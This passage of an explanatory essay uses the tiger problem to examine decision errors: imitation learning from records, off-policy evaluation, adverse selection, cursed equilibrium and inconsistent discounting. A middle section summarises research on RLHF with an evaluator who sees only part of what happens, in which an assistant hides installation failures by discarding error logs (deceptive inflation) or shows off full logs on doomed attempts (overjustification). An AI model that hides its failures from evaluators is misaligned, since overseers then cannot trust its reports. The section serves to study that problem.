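In three runs of twenty pulls, the model that conditioned on its own pulls settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. The model that treated its pulls as interventions found the best arm in all three. (These runs are an illustration at most. With the stated probabilities, neither model should ever pull an arm with a probability above 60%, yet one run has fifteen identical pulls in a row.)

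The corrected update requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box put the prize in it, conditioning on the action would be right. A model can also learn the corrected predictions if the expert is available during training. At each step the model predicts what the expert would do and acts on that prediction. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability the model gives to that action. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. The model's own actions go into the history, but it chose them without access to θ, so it learns not to treat them as evidence about θ.

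Recordings alone don't allow this. As soon as the model picks a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer fits. Another recording that starts with the model's action can't replace it, because θ may have been different there. Even a data set with every possible sequence wouldn't solve the problem, which Ortega and colleagues describe as open. They expect it to matter little when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

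The corrected update fixes the player's beliefs, but the player may still copy the wrong behaviour. An expert who sees the tiger never listens. A player with correct beliefs that imitates this expert draws a position for the tiger at random from its belief and does what the expert would do if the tiger were there. It therefore opens a door at the start, when it should listen.

### Valuing a new policy from old records

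Records can also help estimate how well an untried policy would do. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) studies this problem when the person who made the recorded decisions saw more than the records contain. In the paper's example, a doctor tends to prescribe one drug to wealthier patients, who can afford it. Wealthier patients also tend to recover better whichever drug they take. If the records leave out wealth, the drug looks more effective than it is.

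The standard method, importance sampling, weights each recorded reward by the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy would. The old policy's probabilities depend on the hidden state, so the records are not enough to calculate them. The obvious substitute is how often the old policy took the action given what the records contain.

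Suppose the tiger expert opens the wrong door one time in ten, and we want to estimate the value of always opening the right-hand door at once. The expert opens that door in half of all rounds, so the substitute weight is 2 for those rounds and 0 for the others. Rewards in those rounds average 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the estimate is also −1. The correct weights are 1/0.9 when the door was safe and 1/0.1 when it was not, which give a value of 5 − 50 = −45.

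Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that records can sometimes yield the correct value even though the state stays hidden. Their method needs two separate clues to the state, and for these they use observations from successive time steps. In the tiger problem, suppose the records also include two growls from before the expert's choice. We take the rounds in which the expert opened the right-hand door and sort them by the first growl.

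| First growl | Average reward | Second growls from the right |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | 7.88 | 16.3% |
| From the right | −32.50 | 42.0% |

Both columns change in proportion to the probability that the tiger is on the right, so the average reward falls along a straight line as the share of second growls from the right rises. Over all rounds, whatever the expert did, that share is 50%. Extending the line to 50% gives the correct average reward of −45.

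The general method uses a matrix inverse instead of this line, so it fails when the matrix has no inverse. That would happen here if growls carried no information, because the two rows would be the same. It would also happen if the expert never made a mistake. Both rows would then have an average reward of 10 and 15% of second growls from the right, so there would be no line to extend. The perfect expert's records contain no round in which anyone opened the tiger's door, so no analysis of the growls can correct them.

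Matrices that are barely invertible also cause problems, because small errors in the data become large errors in the estimate. The matrices can be big, and Tennenholtz and colleagues warn that estimating their inverses may require very large samples. They therefore propose a variant for problems in which the hidden and visible parts of the state are separate. Its matrices need only as many rows and columns as there are hidden states.

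They tested this variant on simulated medical records, with ten million sequences of decisions in each of three settings. A parameter from 0 to 1 controlled how strongly the doctor's choices and the rewards depended on hidden facts. In a typical setting, importance sampling became more biased as this parameter increased, and above 0.3 it wrongly ranked the new policy above the doctor's. Their method's estimate stayed the same. They also searched for settings in which their method had no clear advantage, and found one where its estimates became very noisy and another where importance sampling was unbiased despite the confounding.

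### When an offer is bad news

A player that misreads an expert's records wrongly treats its own action as informative. The opposite mistake, ignoring the information in someone else's action, matters most in trade.

Suppose the tiger player has heard a lead of two, so opening the quieter door is worth 6.68. Somebody else owns the right to open that door, has looked behind it and offers to sell the right for 3. An owner who had seen a safe door would open it and collect 10, so only an owner who had seen the tiger would sell for 3. Buying the right and using it would therefore bring −103, not the gain of 3.68 that the player would expect from the sounds alone.

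Economists call this adverse selection. George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* made it famous with the example of used cars, where the seller knows a car's faults and the buyer doesn't. Suppose a car is worth *v* to its owner and 1.5*v* to a buyer who doesn't know *v*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Every car is worth more to the buyer, so every car should be sold.

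The average car is worth 75 to the buyer, who might therefore offer 60 and expect a profit of 15. But only owners whose cars are worth 60 or less to them will accept. Those cars are worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to the buyer, who therefore loses an average of 15 per purchase. At any price *p*, the cars on sale are worth an average of 0.75*p* to the buyer, who loses a quarter of the price. The best offer is therefore 0, and no cars change hands.

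Winning an auction can be bad news for the same reason. Suppose four bidders want an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each has an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 of the true value. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the four is on average 6 too high. If each bidder offers 2 less than its estimate, the winner loses 4 on average. With nine bidders the highest estimate is 8 too high, so bidders facing more rivals should allow for a larger error. This is the winner's curse. (An agent can make a related error with no rivals at all by choosing the highest of its own noisy estimates, which is the optimizer's curse.)

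Bazerman and Samuelson demonstrated the winner's curse in 1983 by auctioning jars of coins to business students. Each jar held $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, turned this mistake into a model. Each player correctly predicts how often the others take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. The parameter χ, from 0 to 1, measures the mistake. A player acts as if, with probability χ, the others choose without regard to their information, and with probability 1 − χ they choose as they really do. By Bayes' rule, the player's belief about the hidden fact *t* after seeing action *a* is then

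$$\hat P(t \mid a) = \chi\,P(t) + (1-\chi)\,P(t \mid a)$$

After another player acts, the player's belief moves only part of the way to what it should be. At χ = 0 the player makes no mistake and the model is the standard equilibrium. At χ = 1 the player learns nothing from what others do.

In the car market, when an owner accepts an offer of *p*, a cursed buyer values the car at 75χ + 0.75*p*(1 − χ). The buyer correctly expects a fraction *p*/100 of owners to accept. The buyer therefore expects the most profit from offering 150χ/(1 + 3χ).

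| χ | Offer | Profit the buyer expects per offer | True average profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 5.63 | −2.25 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 14.06 | −3.52 |

Any χ above 0 leads to a losing offer here. But in the tiger sale, the tiger's penalty is much larger than the reward, so a buyer with a lead of two would pay 3 for the door only if χ were at least 0.97. The harm done by a given degree of cursedness therefore depends on the stakes.

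Eyster and Rabin fitted the model to data from a range of experiments, including common-value auctions, and found that values of χ above 0 fit better than the standard equilibrium. The model predicts the direction of the error correctly but can underestimate its size. When Samuelson and Bazerman (1985) asked people to bid for a company on the same terms as the cars above, most offers fell between 50 and 75, but the model predicts no offer above 37.5 for any value of χ.

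*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) offers a rival explanation, in which bidders think only one or two steps ahead about how others bid. This also explains the winner's curse, along with some overbidding in auctions where each bidder knows what the prize is worth to them. Cursed equilibrium can't explain that overbidding, because the prize's value to each bidder doesn't depend on what the others know.

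Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, challenge both accounts. In part of their experiment, people bid against a computer that used their own earlier bids, so they had little reason to be wrong about their opponent's behaviour. They overbid about as much as before. If that result holds generally, people overbid more because they fail to work out what winning would imply than because they hold false beliefs about other bidders. The best-fitting χ may then describe a set of bids well without measuring what the bidders believed.

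### Judging an agent that sees more

A car owner who takes a faulty car to a mechanic can't tell which parts need replacing. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) uses this as an example of a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another and may have different aims. A conflict of aims isn't enough to cause the problem, because an owner who could see everything the mechanic sees could specify exactly which work to pay for.

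The same gap can affect the training of AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, a program infers rewards from their choices, and further training maximizes those rewards. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an evaluator who sees only part of what the system did.

Let τ be the full course of events, G(τ) its true total reward and o(τ) what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator forms a belief B over the courses of events that could have produced that observation, and judges by the expected total:

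$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\,G(\tau')$$

The evaluator tends to prefer the option with the higher expected total, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if they were about what really happened. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and no randomness in what the evaluator sees, this training favours the policy with the highest average G_obs rather than the highest average G.

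For each course of events, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or 0 if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G_obs falls short. Averaging over everything that may happen under a policy gives

apparent value = true value + average E⁺ − average E⁻

If the truly best policy and the one that training selects are each suboptimal by the other's standard, the selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one. Its average E⁺ minus its average E⁻ must therefore be greater, so E⁺ has risen, E⁻ has fallen, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in E⁺ that comes with a higher apparent value deceptive inflation. They call a fall in E⁻ that comes with a lower true value overjustification, because the agent gives up real reward to make its work look better justified.

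Their main example is a software assistant that installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second package, CUDA. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the driver alone is worth 1. If CUDA also installs, the total is 11, and if it fails, the total is −4. The assistant can also discard error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, but a hidden failure lowers the total to −5. When the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the driver or hid a failure.

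The table gives the values of three policies in two situations. In the first, CUDA installs correctly half the time and the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure at 50%. In the second, CUDA installs correctly one time in ten and the evaluator puts that probability at 90%.

| After installing the driver | True value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 90% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
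|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

With 50% suspicion, training selects the policy that discards errors, and the evaluator overestimates it by 1.5 on average. This is called deceptive inflation. With 90% suspicion, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, but the evaluator would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore selects an attempt that will probably fail, with full logging, to show that nothing is hidden. This is called overjustification, and it results in a loss of 3.5. Making evaluators more suspicious can thus replace one failure with the other.

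In this model, the evaluator's suspicion stays the same whatever the assistant learns to do. An assistant that always tries CUDA and discards errors leaves a short log only when it has failed, so an evaluator who knew this and saw a short log would be certain of a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value would be equal for an evaluator who knew the policy and reasoned correctly, though they call this case unrealistic. Their evaluator resembles a cursed buyer, who doesn't allow for how the seller decides what to offer.

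### What stays ambiguous when the evaluator's beliefs are known

If the designers knew the evaluator's beliefs, they could try to infer the true rewards from the feedback. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback and beliefs together determine the total reward of every course of events, up to a constant, which affects no choice, and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of every change to the rewards that leaves the evaluator's expected total the same after every observation.

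A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether the assistant discards errors or logs them in full. Suppose the evaluator considers the two equally likely. Adding 2 to the reward for success with errors discarded and subtracting 2 from the reward for success with full logging then leaves the feedback unchanged, so no amount of feedback can rule out the new rewards. If CUDA installs correctly half the time, the new rewards make discarding errors worth 4 and logging them worth 2.5, which reverses their ranking.

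In other problems the ambiguity disappears. In Lang and colleagues' second example, the assistant can install another package, NumPy, but success leaves no message unless the assistant turns on long, unwelcome logs. The evaluator can't tell a silent success from stopping early. But the total reward is the sum of the rewards for individual states, and comparisons between other courses of events determine enough of those rewards to work out the rewards for both outcomes.

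Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated evaluator in four situations, two from each example. Standard training chose a suboptimal policy every time, while training that used the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. It failed in the CUDA example with 50% suspicion, where the agent still discarded errors. It succeeded with 90% suspicion, but they attribute this to luck because the feedback was ambiguous there too. They also construct a case in which some rewards consistent with the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard training does.

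Specifying a person's belief over every possible course of events is hardly practical. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment they cite, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designers know that an evaluator believed this, they can attribute the good rating to grasping, even though the hand never grasped the ball.

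In this model, each course of events has a list of true feature strengths λ, and each observation gives the evaluator a list of believed strengths ε. The evaluator attaches a fixed value to each feature. The ambiguity disappears if every true list λ is a weighted sum of believed lists ε, where the weights may be negative. If there are no prior restrictions on the feature values, this condition is also necessary.

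For example, let the features be "package installed" and "errors discarded". Suppose the evaluator believes their strengths are (1, 0.5) after seeing a success message and (0, 0.5) after seeing an empty log. An installation with full logging has true strengths of (1, 0), which is the first list minus the second. Its value is therefore the rating of the success message minus the rating of the empty log, even though the evaluator is never sure that the errors were logged. If an empty log led to (0, 0) instead, no weighted sum of the two lists would give (1, 0), and the ambiguity would remain. The evaluator's beliefs need not be accurate, as long as they are known and varied enough.

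### When the model of beliefs is inexact

Designers will know an evaluator's beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred total rewards. The size of those errors depends on how clearly the feedback distinguishes different rewards. Lang and Forré instead allow a substitute for the true model of beliefs, provided that it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the true model allows and that it leaves no ambiguity itself. They suggest building such substitutes from the internal representations of large AI models, but this proposal is preliminary and they haven't tested it.

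Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a program that learns rewards from preferences but calculates its beliefs about the hidden state with an imperfect model of the world. The preferences themselves follow correct beliefs, so the results don't cover an evaluator who is misled. Zolnouri and Cayci split the error in the learned rewards into a part that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, a part due to a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable, and a part due to the program's wrong beliefs, which more comparisons alone don't remove.

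These wrong beliefs could get worse at every step, because each update uses the imperfect model again. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error in the belief stays below a fixed limit, proportional to the error in the model, if

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

Here κ_P measures how much the possible next states from any two present states overlap, and κ_Φ measures how much the possible observations from any two states overlap. Each runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). The accumulated error is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error a single step can add.

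The tiger problem doesn't meet this condition. The growl distributions for a tiger on the left and a tiger on the right overlap by 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, so κ_Φ is 0.3. The tiger stays where it is while the player listens, so κ_P is 0 and α is 3.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the error may still stay small, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. To bring α below 1, the tiger would need at least a 34% chance of changing doors between growls, and a growl from three steps ago would then be almost useless for locating it.

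## Discounting the future too steeply or inconsistently

A tiger player can have a correct belief and a correct model of what it will hear, and still choose badly because it gives later rewards the wrong weight.

Whether discounting is an error depends on the true objective. If somebody cancels the game with probability 10% after every step, a discount factor of 0.9 belongs to the objective because it is the probability that the game continues, and a player that ignored it would overrate listening. If nobody ever cancels the game, a player that does exactly the same calculation with a factor of 0.9 misstates the objective and underrates listening.

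Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, model a person and a machine that share control of a task. The task has an objective criterion, and the person and the machine each have a subjective one, which may discount the future differently. They add that even the machine's designer generally doesn't know the objective criterion.

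For people, the choice of criterion is disputed because someone's preferences may change as a reward gets closer. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, argue for judging a decision by the preferences the person holds well in advance, when all the consequences are still in the future. They concede that economists haven't agreed on this, but report that a rival standard, which considers the person's preferences at every moment, often leads to the same conclusions. Below, the true objective in the tiger problem is undiscounted unless stated otherwise.

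### Three forms of discounting

Let D(d) be the weight an agent gives to a reward *d* steps away. The three common forms are

$$\text{exponential: } D(d)=\gamma^d \qquad \text{hyperbolic: } D(d)=\frac{1}{1+kd} \qquad \text{quasi-hyperbolic: } D(0)=1,\;\; D(d)=\beta\,\delta^d \text{ for } d\ge 1$$

Exponential discounting reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction, 1 − γ, for each step of delay. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. A discounted reward of 1 at every step forever is worth as much as an undiscounted reward of 1 at every step for that many steps. The horizon is 10 steps if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and with γ at 0.9, those ten or more steps away carry about 35% of the total weight.

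Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and then flattens. With *k* at 1, the first step of delay halves a reward's weight, while the tenth reduces the remaining weight by only 9%. The weights add up to infinity, so the effective horizon is not finite. The quasi-hyperbolic form applies a single penalty β to everything that isn't immediate and discounts exponentially from there. A β below 1 is called present bias.

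| Delay in steps | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that people can't be exponential discounters. An exponential discounter who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow would give a day one year from now a weight of 0.99³⁶⁵, or 0.026. They would value today about 40 times as much as that day, which nobody does. Any noticeable impatience over a few days therefore points to one of the other forms of discounting. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the quasi-hyperbolic form because they think the important difference is between now and later, but they admit that little evidence compares the forms directly.

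O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn that these weights apply to experiences, not payments. Someone who can freely save and borrow should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates, however impatient they are. Many experiments have had people choose between earlier and later payments, so these experiments may not have measured impatience at all. One experiment they cite used both money and unpleasant work, and found present bias only for the work.

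### Paying now to learn something useful later

A player that can see through the doors opens the safe one at once and receives 10. No discount factor changes that choice, because there is nothing to wait for. A player that can't see through them has to give up 1 now to listen for a growl, so that it can choose better later. Discounting shrinks the later benefit but not the immediate loss, so steep discounting does harm here only because the player can't see behind the doors.

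The harm starts at a lead of two, where opening is worth 6.68. With γ at 0.9, being at a lead of one is worth 4.09 to the player, and listening at a lead of two is worth

−1 + 0.9 × (0.829 × 9.40 + 0.171 × 4.09) = 6.64

The player therefore opens, though listening is worth 7.84 without discounting. The two options have equal value at a discount factor of about 0.904. Below this, the player always opens at a lead of two, and its policy has an undiscounted value of 3.99 at the start of the game instead of 5.16. The loss doesn't grow as γ falls further, because at a lead of one even a player that cares only about the immediate reward prefers listening, which gives −1, to opening a door, which gives an expected −6.5.

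A discount factor of 0.904 corresponds to an effective horizon of just over ten steps. That is more than twice the 4.24 growls the best policy needs on average, but it is still too short because listening and opening are close in value. Without discounting, the situation after the next growl is worth 8.84 on average. Discounting it by about a tenth removes roughly 0.88, which is most of the 1.17 by which listening beats opening. General limits on the loss from a wrong discount factor exist, but here the result depends on the small gap between the two actions.

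Both the player's choice and its estimates are wrong. With γ at 0.9, it values the game at 2.68 at the start, 1.31 less than its own policy earns. Underestimating the game can make the player lose reward if it is allowed to decline to play and receive 0. With γ below 0.56, it declines before hearing a growl and gives up the whole 5.16.

### Preference reversals

Steep exponential discounting at least leads to stable plans, whereas hyperbolic discounting can make an agent abandon its own plan. An agent that weights a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + d) prefers 5 now to 10 in two steps, because the 10 is worth only 10/3 = 3.33 to it. If both rewards are three steps further away, the 5 is worth 5/4 = 1.25 and the 10 is worth 10/6 = 1.67, so the agent plans to wait for the 10. Three steps later it faces the first choice again and takes the 5, although it has learned nothing new and only the delays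 have changed.

An exponential discounter can't reverse its preference in this way. The reward of 10 always comes two steps after the reward of 5, so its weight relative to the 5 is γ² however far away they are. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the reversal happens when the smaller reward becomes immediate. If β is 0.4 and δ is 1, the agent values the 10 at 4 and the 5 at 2 beforehand, so it prefers the 10. Once the 5 is available immediately, the agent values it at 5 and the 10 still at 4, so it prefers the 5.

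The same thing happens to a tiger player with present bias. At a lead of one, all payoffs at a lead of two are still in the future, so β scales them equally. The player compares 7.84 for listening with 6.68 for opening and intends to wait for the third growl. At a lead of two, the 6.68 is immediate and listening is worth only −1 + β × 8.84, so the player opens if β is below 0.87.

*Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) quotes an estimate of 0.73 for inexperienced payday-loan borrowers. At that value, listening would be worth 5.46. The loans and the growls have different time scales, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the bias needed to spoil the plan isn't extreme.

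### Can an uncertain hazard justify it?

Peter Sozou argued in 1998 that hyperbolic weights can be exactly right. The argument starts from the chance that a promised reward disappears before it arrives. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the derivation. If rewards disappear at a constant known rate λ, called the hazard rate, a reward survives a delay of *t* with probability e^(−λt), and the agent should discount exponentially. If the agent doesn't know the rate, it should average over the possible ones. Suppose its uncertainty about λ has an exponential distribution with mean *k*. The average is then

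$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

The hyperbolic discount curve flattens because a reward survives a long delay mostly when the hazard is low, and a little more delay then does little harm.

The argument justifies the weights but not the reversal. Suppose *k* is 1 in the same choice between 5 in three steps and 10 in five, and both rewards survive the first three steps. Their survival is evidence that the hazard is low, so by Bayes' rule the expected rate falls from 1 to 1/4, and the correct weight for a delay of *d* becomes 1/(1 + d/4). The 10 is now worth 10/1.5 = 6.67, which is more than 5, so the agent should keep waiting as it planned. An agent that still uses the weight 1/(1 + d) reverses its choice because it ignores the evidence from those three steps.

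Dasgupta and Maskin make this objection in general terms in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*. Most people asked in February would choose seven hours of tax work on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April, but are tempted to postpone it as April approaches. On Sozou's account, they should become more determined to do the work early, because the longer the task has gone without disappearing, the less likely it is to disappear. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that "hyperbolic discounting" covers two different things. Sozou compares separate decisions about near and distant rewards, whereas a preference reversal takes place within a single decision as time passes. A hazard known to decline over time doesn't explain the reversal either, because it would leave the preference between the two April dates unchanged from February to the end of March.

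They offer another explanation, in which the hazard is known but a reward may arrive early. Suppose 5 is due in three steps and 10 in five. Each may come early, with a probability of 10% per step spread evenly over the time before it is due, and the hazard rate is 0.5, so a reward has a 61% chance of surviving each step. At the start the 10 is worth 2.25 and the 5 is worth 1.56, so the agent should choose the 10. If neither has come early after three steps, the 10 is worth only 4.43, and the agent should switch to the 5, which is about to arrive. This reversal is not an error, because the agent has learned that the 10 did not come in the first three steps. Part of the 10's initial value came from the chance of getting it early, and most of that chance has gone.

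Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution may have adapted animals' urges to situations where rewards arrive at uncertain times. Their main example is birds waiting for fruit to ripen. The same urges would mislead an animal when the arrival times are fixed, as they often are in experiments.

The defence depends on what the agent has learned and on whether the risk is real. A tiger player that faces a known 10% chance of cancellation is right to open at a lead of two. If the player doesn't know how likely cancellation is, it should become more patient each time it hears another growl without the game being cancelled. A player that plans to wait but then opens early, with no news except the growls it expected, has become less patient instead.

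Experimenters have tried to rule out such risks by delaying both rewards, so that both are equally certain. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that if the bias applies only to rewards available now, this delay removes the bias along with the risk.

### Agents that do and don't foresee their own reversals

An agent whose preferences will change has to predict its later choices before it can value its present ones. A naive agent assumes its preferences will stay the same, while a sophisticated agent knows how they will change and takes this into account when planning. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds a resolute agent, which acts on its initial preferences even if they later change. The paper proves that all three behave optimally with exponential discounting, so the distinction matters only for other forms of discounting.

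Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, turn the naive and sophisticated agents into programs that differ in a single number. Each program passes an assumed delay *d* through its calculation of action values:

$$EU_{s,d}(a) = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[EU_{s',\,d+1}(a')\right]$$

U(s, a) is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state and *a′* is the action the agent expects to take there. The naive agent predicts *a′* using a delay of d + 1, so it assumes its later self will value rewards by their delay from today. The sophisticated agent predicts *a′* with the delay reset to 0, which is how it will actually choose. Both agents still weight the resulting rewards by their delay from the present.

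An agent can take one of two routes. The short route reaches a reward of 5 after three steps, where the agent can stop or go on to a reward of 10 two steps later. The long route reaches the 10 in six steps without passing the 5. With *k* = 1, the naive agent predicts its choice at the third step using values discounted from the start. These are 5/4 = 1.25 for the 5 and 10/6 = 1.67 for the 10, so it expects to go on. It takes the short route because it values that route at 1.67 and the long one at 10/7 = 1.43. At the third step, however, the 5 is worth 5 and the 10 is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so it stops for the 5. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would stop there, so it values the short route at 1.25, takes the long one and gets the 10.

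The naive agent's action value is biased upward, because it estimates 1.67 for a route that will give it 1.25 by its own weights. Foresight doesn't always improve the outcome. If the long route took eight steps, the sophisticated agent would value it at 10/9 = 1.11, choose the short route, and take the reward of 5 as it had predicted.

Foresight can even lead to worse play in the tiger game. Let β be 0.88 and δ be 1, so that opening at a lead of two is worth 6.68. The naive player expects to play perfectly from the next step on, values listening at −1 + 0.88 × 8.84 = 6.78, and listens. A sophisticated player that expects always to open at a lead of two values listening at only 6.61, because the next growl may reduce the lead and it would later stop too early again. It therefore opens, as it expected to. If it instead expected to wait for a lead of three, it would wait. Foresight can worsen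 play in this way only when β is between about 0.87 and 0.89. *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) reports that awareness of future self-control problems can likewise reduce or increase overconsumption of addictive products, depending on the environment.

Evans and colleagues also extend their programs to agents that can't see the state. The agent averages the discounted values over its belief, so a single model can combine a false belief with inconsistent discounting. They test whether the model's explanations of behaviour match people's.

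In the first test, 120 people saw a character either head for a vegetarian café but go into a doughnut shop on the way, or take a longer route that avoided the shop. They had already seen signs that the character preferred the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second test, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing those signs, and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly. In the third test, a character chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed.

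That last figure has a margin of seven points either way, so it is consistent with an even split. All three tests compare the model with observers' intuitions about a drawing, so they give some evidence that people think of others as naive or sophisticated planners, but very little about whether people plan that way themselves.

### Partly naive agents

Most people probably fall between the two types, knowing that they will be tempted but underestimating how much. *Futile Attempts at Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2009) shows that a smaller misperception can do more harm than a larger one.

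In this model, a person can impose a penalty on their own later misbehaviour, at a price that rises with the penalty. Gamblers do this when they ask casinos near their home to refuse them entry. Suppose giving in to a temptation brings a pleasure of 10 now and a harm of 15 later. If β is really 0.4, the harm counts for only 6 at the moment of choice, so it takes a penalty of at least 4 to stop the person. Suppose also that a penalty of *k* has a price of k²/10, and that the person buys the smallest penalty they think will work. The last column gives the total without discounting.

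| What the person believes β to be | Penalty they choose | Do they give in? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | Yes | −5 |
| 0.60 | 1 | Yes | −6.10 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | Yes | −8.13 |
| 0.41 | 3.85 | Yes | −10.33 |
| 0.40 | 4 | No | −1.60 |

The person gives in to the temptation in every row except the last. Across those rows, as their belief gets closer to the truth, they spend more on a penalty that doesn't stop them and then suffer the penalty too. They therefore do worst when their self-knowledge is almost complete, even though complete self-knowledge gives the best result.

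This result requires a finely adjustable penalty and a temptation with only two options. If the person had to choose between penalties of 0 and 5, the misperception at 0.41 would not harm their self-control, because 5 is enough. If they could give in by degrees, a slightly too small penalty would still achieve most of its purpose. Heidhues and Kőszegi also find that a person who assigns some probability to the true β does better as that probability rises.

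Misperception has a different effect when people draw conclusions from their own past behaviour. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack study an agent that remembers what it did but not why, and never doubts its flattering view of its own patience. Someone who smokes more than they expected to may conclude that smoking must be especially enjoyable or useful. If β̃ is the believed value of β, κ is the future harm per unit consumed and *l* is the weight of long-run experience in judging the pleasure, then the agent ends up overestimating the pleasure by

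$$\frac{(\tilde\beta-\beta)\,\kappa}{1-l}$$

With β at 0.7, β̃ at 0.9, κ at 10 and *l* at 0.5, the overestimate is 4. If each further unit brings 1 less benefit than the one before, present bias alone raises consumption by 3 units above what the agent would want in advance, and the false belief adds another 2. With β̃ at 0.8, the false belief would add only 1. A smaller misperception therefore does less harm in decisions about how much to consume. In decisions about when to do something, Heidhues and colleagues find that a smaller misperception can do either less harm or more.

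The agent in this model eventually predicts its own behaviour perfectly but remains wrong about the reason for it. Heidhues and colleagues think this may have happened to the payday-loan borrowers. Inexperienced borrowers had an estimated β of 0.73 and believed it was 0.92, while for experienced borrowers both estimates were 0.86. If experience had only taught them about their impatience, the belief should have fallen to 0.73, but the estimated β rose as well. The experienced borrowers also still overestimated how they would respond to a new incentive to borrow less.

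### Planning a few steps and guessing the rest

An agent can also neglect the future by not calculating it. Planners often look only *n* steps ahead and put a guess V̂ in place of everything after that:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^n\,\hat V(s_n)$$

A planner needs to look only one step ahead if its value estimate V̂ is correct. If V̂ is set to 0 instead, a planner that looks *n* steps ahead ignores all rewards after those steps.

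A tiger player that replans after every growl but counts only its next two actions opens a door too early. At a lead of two, it values listening at 6.62 and opening at 6.68, so it opens, and its policy is worth 3.99. It undervalues listening because, if the next growl reduces the lead to one, it has only one action left in its plan and sees no way to recover. When it counts three actions, it values listening at 7.43 and chooses optimally.

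A good estimate of what an unfinished game is worth can replace looking further ahead. Suppose the player looks only one action ahead and assumes that an unfinished game is always worth the same amount *G*. It listens when *G* − 1 is more than the value of opening. For any *G* from 7.68 to 10.40, it correctly listens at a lead of two and opens at a lead of three. QMDP plays this game perfectly because it amounts to using a *G* of 10. With a *G* of 6, the player opens at a lead of two, as a steep discounter would. With a *G* above 11, it never opens a door, because opening is always worth less than 10.

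A poor guess about the value of what lies beyond the planning horizon can make an agent impatient if it is too low, or cause endless delay if it is too high. Planning further ahead reduces the influence of the guess, although a short horizon can help an agent whose model of distant events is bad.

### Counting means as ends

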